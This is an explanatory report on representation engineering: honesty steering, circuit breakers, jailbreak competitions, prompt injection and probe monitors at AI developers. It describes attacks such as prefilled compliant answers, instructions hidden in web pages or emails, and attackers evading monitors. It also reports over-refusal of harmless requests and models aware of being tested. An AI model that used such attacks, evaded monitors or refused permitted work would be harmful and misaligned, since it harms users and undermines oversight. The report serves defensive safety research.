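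In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept, scoring 0.940 where guessing gives 0.5, but they scored only 0.098 for steering. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023 with utility, or how good a situation is for someone. The direction from logistic regression was the most accurate at identifying the better of two scenarios, but adding or subtracting it changed the model's text little or not at all. So a direction that detects lying well may not make a model more honest when added to its activations.

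The closest comparison on honesty itself used Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they had the knowledge. The team compared steering to fine-tuning, example conversations, instructions to be honest and several other techniques. They made one of their steering vectors from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions that Zou and colleagues had published. Almost every technique helped to some extent, but steering was less reliable than the best three: fine-tuning on general honesty data, showing the model 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, and having it continue plain text without the usual chat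 format.

Fine-tuning worked without examples about the censored topics. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers included 26 percent of the relevant facts before fine-tuning and 73 percent afterward. This weakens Zou's objection that training requires data on the particular behavior, although someone still has to assemble the honest examples. Casademunt and colleagues also found that filling the prompt with random chats unrelated to truthfulness made the models noticeably more honest. Some of these methods may therefore work by disrupting the censorship rather than by giving the model a general preference for honesty.

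The *AI Safety at the Frontier* digest of research from November 2025 gives a similar ranking. It reports that fine-tuning worked best for increasing honesty, and that changing weights can work better than changing activations. LoRRA has features of both approaches. It fine-tunes the model toward a pattern of activations instead of a text, so it needs no labeled answers.

### From 128 examples to new situations

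Zou claimed that about 128 examples are enough to generalize, for control as well as reading, and even in agentic settings. LoRRA uses more than that. Its honesty training ran for 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, so it used 640 to 1,280 examples, all from a general set of instructions.

The 2023 paper has some evidence from an agentic setting, though not about honesty. Zou and colleagues used LoRRA to make models less immoral and less power-seeking, and had them play 30 text-based games. The 7B model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its average reward barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4.

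Later work supports the claim that a vector can generalize from a few examples. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that vectors optimized on one example affected whether models refused requests and made up facts across many inputs. Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction reduced deception in the game Among Us, where an impostor has to lie to win, and doubled the rate at which an audit uncovered behaviors that models had been trained to hide.

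But a steering method that makes one model more honest can make another less so. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, extracted honesty directions much as Zou had and tested seven models on MASK. Steering at a single layer raised Mistral-7B's score from 18.9 to 40.7 percent, but lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's from 27.0 to 24.4 and Qwen-2.5-14B's from 23.4 to 20.9. Spreading the change over many layers, with most of it in the middle, raised the two Qwen scores to 33.9 and 30.1. It also beat LoRRA on both models where they compared the two methods. They tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK but reported results for the whole benchmark, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

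### Damage to other abilities

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that every increase in steering strength made the answers less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, steering too strongly eventually weakened even the concept they wanted to add.

Herbster and colleagues tried to limit the damage by steering only where necessary. Adding the same vector to every token reduced general abilities the most and made the model repeat itself over long conversations. Their alternatives compute each token's honesty score and steer only the tokens that score below a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0 and honest text typically scores 2, a token that scores −1 gets a push of 3, while a token that scores 1 gets none. Like the piecewise operation, this method depends on the activation's position, but it corrects dishonest activations, which the piecewise operation would exaggerate.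 Selective steering preserved more of the models' abilities and caused much less repetition, although one version still reduced Llama's capabilities to some extent when used for honesty.

Some models also resist steering. Researchers studying what they call endogenous steering resistance found that Llama-3.3-70B, when steered toward an irrelevant subject, sometimes broke off and returned to the question while the steering was still on. A vector that works in the first sentence may therefore lose its effect later in the answer.

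### What developers use steering for

Steering can be useful even if it doesn't make a deployed model more honest than prompting does. In the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that impressed Nanda, Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. A prompt telling the model that it isn't being tested is a poor substitute, because the model could treat the prompt as part of the test.

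Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Researchers can monitor them to see whether training is changing a model's character. They can also add the direction for an unwanted trait during training, so that the weights shift less toward the trait, and stop adding it once training ends.

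Steering can also produce answers for other methods to use. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude looked for ways to make other models less sycophantic. Nearly all of Claude's proposals involved training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude steered the model away from sycophancy to get cleaner examples than prompting, the standard approach, provides. *Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty* proposes giving an AI judge a steered, more honest answer to compare with the original, so that the judge can notice manipulation even when the original contains no false statement.

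## Do circuit breakers stop harmful output?

In the talk's second application, preventing harm, Zou wanted a model that could not complete a harmful answer even after an attacker had got past its refusals.

### Why refusals fail

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but Zou argued that this protection depends on the model's initial decision about whether to refuse. A model that explains how to build a bomb passes through a series of internal states as it writes the steps. Refusal training teaches it to enter a refusing state instead, but the harmful states remain, and each still leads readily to the next. An attacker who gets the model past its first decision therefore tends to get the whole answer. Training against known jailbreaks blocks those attacks but not new ones.

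*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind this part of the talk, reports a result that fits the diagnosis. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4 percent of plain harmful requests, but with 84.9 percent when the attacker supplied the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

Zou's remedy was to disrupt the harmful states themselves. He described the effect as a kind of allergic reaction, which can start at any point in the answer and usually turns the rest into nonsense. Training then has to cover the kinds of harmful output developers want to prevent, but not every prompt that might produce them.

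### Representation Rerouting

The paper's main technique, Representation Rerouting, uses two sets of texts. The circuit breaker set consists of harmful requests and answers that Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. The retain set consists of ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 3 already refused harmful requests fairly well, so they added refusals to its retain set to preserve that ability. They also removed the requests from some harmful examples, because a model that sees the request may start to refuse, in which case its harmful representations never appear.

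As in LoRRA, training adjusts small added matrices and compares the new model's representations with the original model's on the same text. For harmful text, the rerouting loss is

ReLU( r_new · r_old / (|r_new| |r_old|) )

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. If the original representation is (1,0), the loss is 0.6 for a new representation of (0.6,0.8) and 0 for (0,1). The loss is also 0 for the opposite direction, (−1,0), so moving a representation beyond perpendicular doesn't lower it further.

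For harmless text, the retain loss is the distance |r_new − r_old|. If the original is (0,2) and the new representation is (0.3,1.6), the loss is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. At step t of T, the total is

α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150. During training, the weight on breaking the harmful representations falls from about 10 to 5, while the weight on preserving the rest rises from near 0 to 5. At step 75 the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, so the losses in the two examples add up to 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. The run took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

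These formulas contain no reading vector, so the training examples alone determine what counts as harmful. This limits how far the protection extends. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted attacks best in categories similar to the one it was trained on. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

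### The results of June 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The table gives the average attack success rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, scored out of ten.

| Model | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 7.60 |
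| Mistral-7B, trained against one attack | 31.7 | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 9.8 | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1 | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 3.8 | 8.00 |
| Cygnet | 0.8 | 8.21 |

The second row supports Zou's point about patching. The model in that row was trained against one attack, which succeeded slightly less often than it did against the circuit-breaker model (7.8 percent compared with 11.2 percent). But another attack succeeded 68.7 percent of the time.

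Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations, so its score can't be attributed to circuit breakers alone. Zou said harmful output fell by "maybe about two orders of magnitude", but the averages show a reduction by a factor of about 48. All of Cygnet's remaining failures came from one attack, which requires direct access to the model's internals.

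Zou also said the models kept essentially all their capabilities. Benchmark scores support this, but the models also refused harmless requests more often. On 500 such requests from real users, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent and Mistral's from 2.0 to 3.4 percent. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6 percent of the same requests.

The method also worked on a model that accepts images. Images altered to provoke harmful answers succeeded 91.0 percent of the time against the original model and 14.3 percent against the one with circuit breakers. Instructing the model to refuse unsafe questions did not help, as the images then succeeded 96.2 percent of the time. Zou and colleagues also tested agents, using 100 requests they wrote for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. When they forced the model to begin its reply with a call to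 the relevant tool, circuit breakers reduced compliance from 82 to 14 percent. The model's score on ordinary tool use rose slightly.

Zou and colleagues also tried monitoring, which doesn't change the model's weights. A probe read the activations at every token of the answer, and the system replaced the answer with a refusal if the probe flagged any token. They set the threshold so that the system refused about as many harmless requests as the circuit-breaker model did. Averaged over plain harmful requests and four attacks, the success rate against Llama 3 was 32.6 percent with no defense, 9.0 percent with a linear probe, 6.8 percent with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1 percent with circuit breakers. The monitors had an easier test than these numbers suggest, because the attackers didn't know about them and so didn't try to evade them.

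### The jailbreaking competition

Zou said the final test of security is in the real world, and his company, Gray Swan, had run such a test as a competition. It opened on 7 September 2024 with 25 anonymized models, including Cygnet models. According to Gray Swan's *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, a model counted as jailbroken once a participant got it to comply with three harmful requests from a short list. Zou told the workshop that all the models other than Cygnet were jailbroken within about the first hour, and that some Cygnet models had gone a full month without being jailbroken.

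Asked whether anyone had jailbroken Cygnet, Zou said one of the models had some jailbreaks. He did not regard it as completely jailbroken, because the output was borderline, often because the attacker had supplied harmful text for the model to repeat. He added that participants had no access to the weights. Someone with access could probably still jailbreak the model, and he thought it was probably not robust against fine-tuning.

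The competition had ended by 11 October, according to syvb (2024), a prize-winner. Gray Swan's closing announcement (2024) lists 631 participants and 100,000 attempts but gives no result for any model. The best account of the outcome is *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* by Ayla Croft, a participant who later co-wrote a paper with Zou. She reports that three Cygnet models were still unbroken at the end of the extended month. The three-request rule may explain how one of them could produce borderline output and still count as unbroken.

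This is better evidence than a benchmark, because hundreds of people could win money by finding new attacks. But they had to succeed with a single prompt and could not follow up. Croft also saw Gray Swan's automated guardrails redact answers she had obtained from many of the models. If those guardrails also covered Cygnet, they account for some of its resistance.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells defenses of this kind. Co-founders Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson described its defensive product, Cygnal, in *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a 2026 Latent Space interview. Cygnal is a separate filter model that checks another model's inputs and outputs, including its tool use. Both men co-wrote the 2024 paper, which called input and output filters cumbersome and resource-intensive. They now say that a small filter adds little overhead and that companies need one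 because each has its own policies to enforce.

### Later tests

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a stronger attack with full access to the released models succeeded every time, although they considered such access unrealistic for models with private weights.

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. *D-Judge* (2026) tests circuit breakers in longer conversations, as a comparison for its own defense, which rewrites a model's replies to mislead attackers who use automated feedback to improve their next message. Five multi-turn attacks succeeded 45.6 percent of the time on average against the ordinary Llama-3-8B and 17.0 percent of the time against the version with circuit breakers. The new defense alone reduced the rate to 10.7 percent, and the two defenses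 together reduced it to 3.0 percent.

Circuit breakers therefore prevented about 63 percent of the multi-turn attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 90 percent in the original tests. Researchers with no stake in the method found this substantial effect on a kind of attack that Zou and colleagues had not trained against or tested. But one attempt in six still succeeded, so circuit breakers are more plausible as one layer of a defense than as a complete defense.

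### Zou's warning about benchmarks

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, another FAR.AI talk from December 2025, Zou warned that benchmarks such as HarmBench give a false sense of security because the harmful behaviors are fixed in advance and the attacks don't adapt to the defense. The warning therefore applies to his own 2024 results, which came largely from HarmBench. He and his colleagues had also used fixed attacks from HarmBench to choose the training settings.

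He presented a larger competition, held in March and April 2025 and described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their own rules, across 44 scenarios. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 30, and participants got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behavior. The most effective attacks were indirect ones that hide instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. They succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed into the chat.

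The competition provides little evidence about circuit breakers, because the models came from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the paper lists none from Gray Swan. The results do show how much protection the usual defenses gave at the time. They also show little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so making models more capable would not solve the problem by itself. Zou nevertheless ended his talk hopefully, saying that some recent models were making "incredible progress".

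### Safeguards in 2026

Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported similar progress at the same time in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), which compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed over 7 hours to break the second. The team had still broken every model it tested. Davies attributed the gains to deliberate investment by companies, but this investment was very selective. One model withstood his team for about 5 hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests.

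By July 2026, the best safeguards had become much stronger than the rest. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives costs of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that failed. Another FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100 percent of the time.

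Newer models resist most attempts to get harmful output, but not all. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt obtains help with chemical weapons at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. In practice, a developer may notice and block the account long before that.

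Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind reports using Representation Rerouting in its papers on these safeguards. Both have instead adopted something close to the monitoring that Zou and colleagues tested as an alternative. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout each conversation and passes about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a separate language model for a closer look. The final score combines both judgments:

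0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. It also makes different mistakes from classifiers that use only the text, so the two work better together than either does alone. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Cunningham and colleagues cite the circuit-breaker paper only as related work.

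Google DeepMind has put probes into the public version of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compare their probes with simpler designs, citing the circuit-breaker paper for one of them. They found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, so they designed new probes that look for the most suspicious tokens instead of averaging over the whole text. Both companies trained their probes on labeled examples of harmful and harmless conversations, so these systems don't support Zou's claim that his approach needs no labels. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. Zou and colleagues had not tested their own probes against such attackers.
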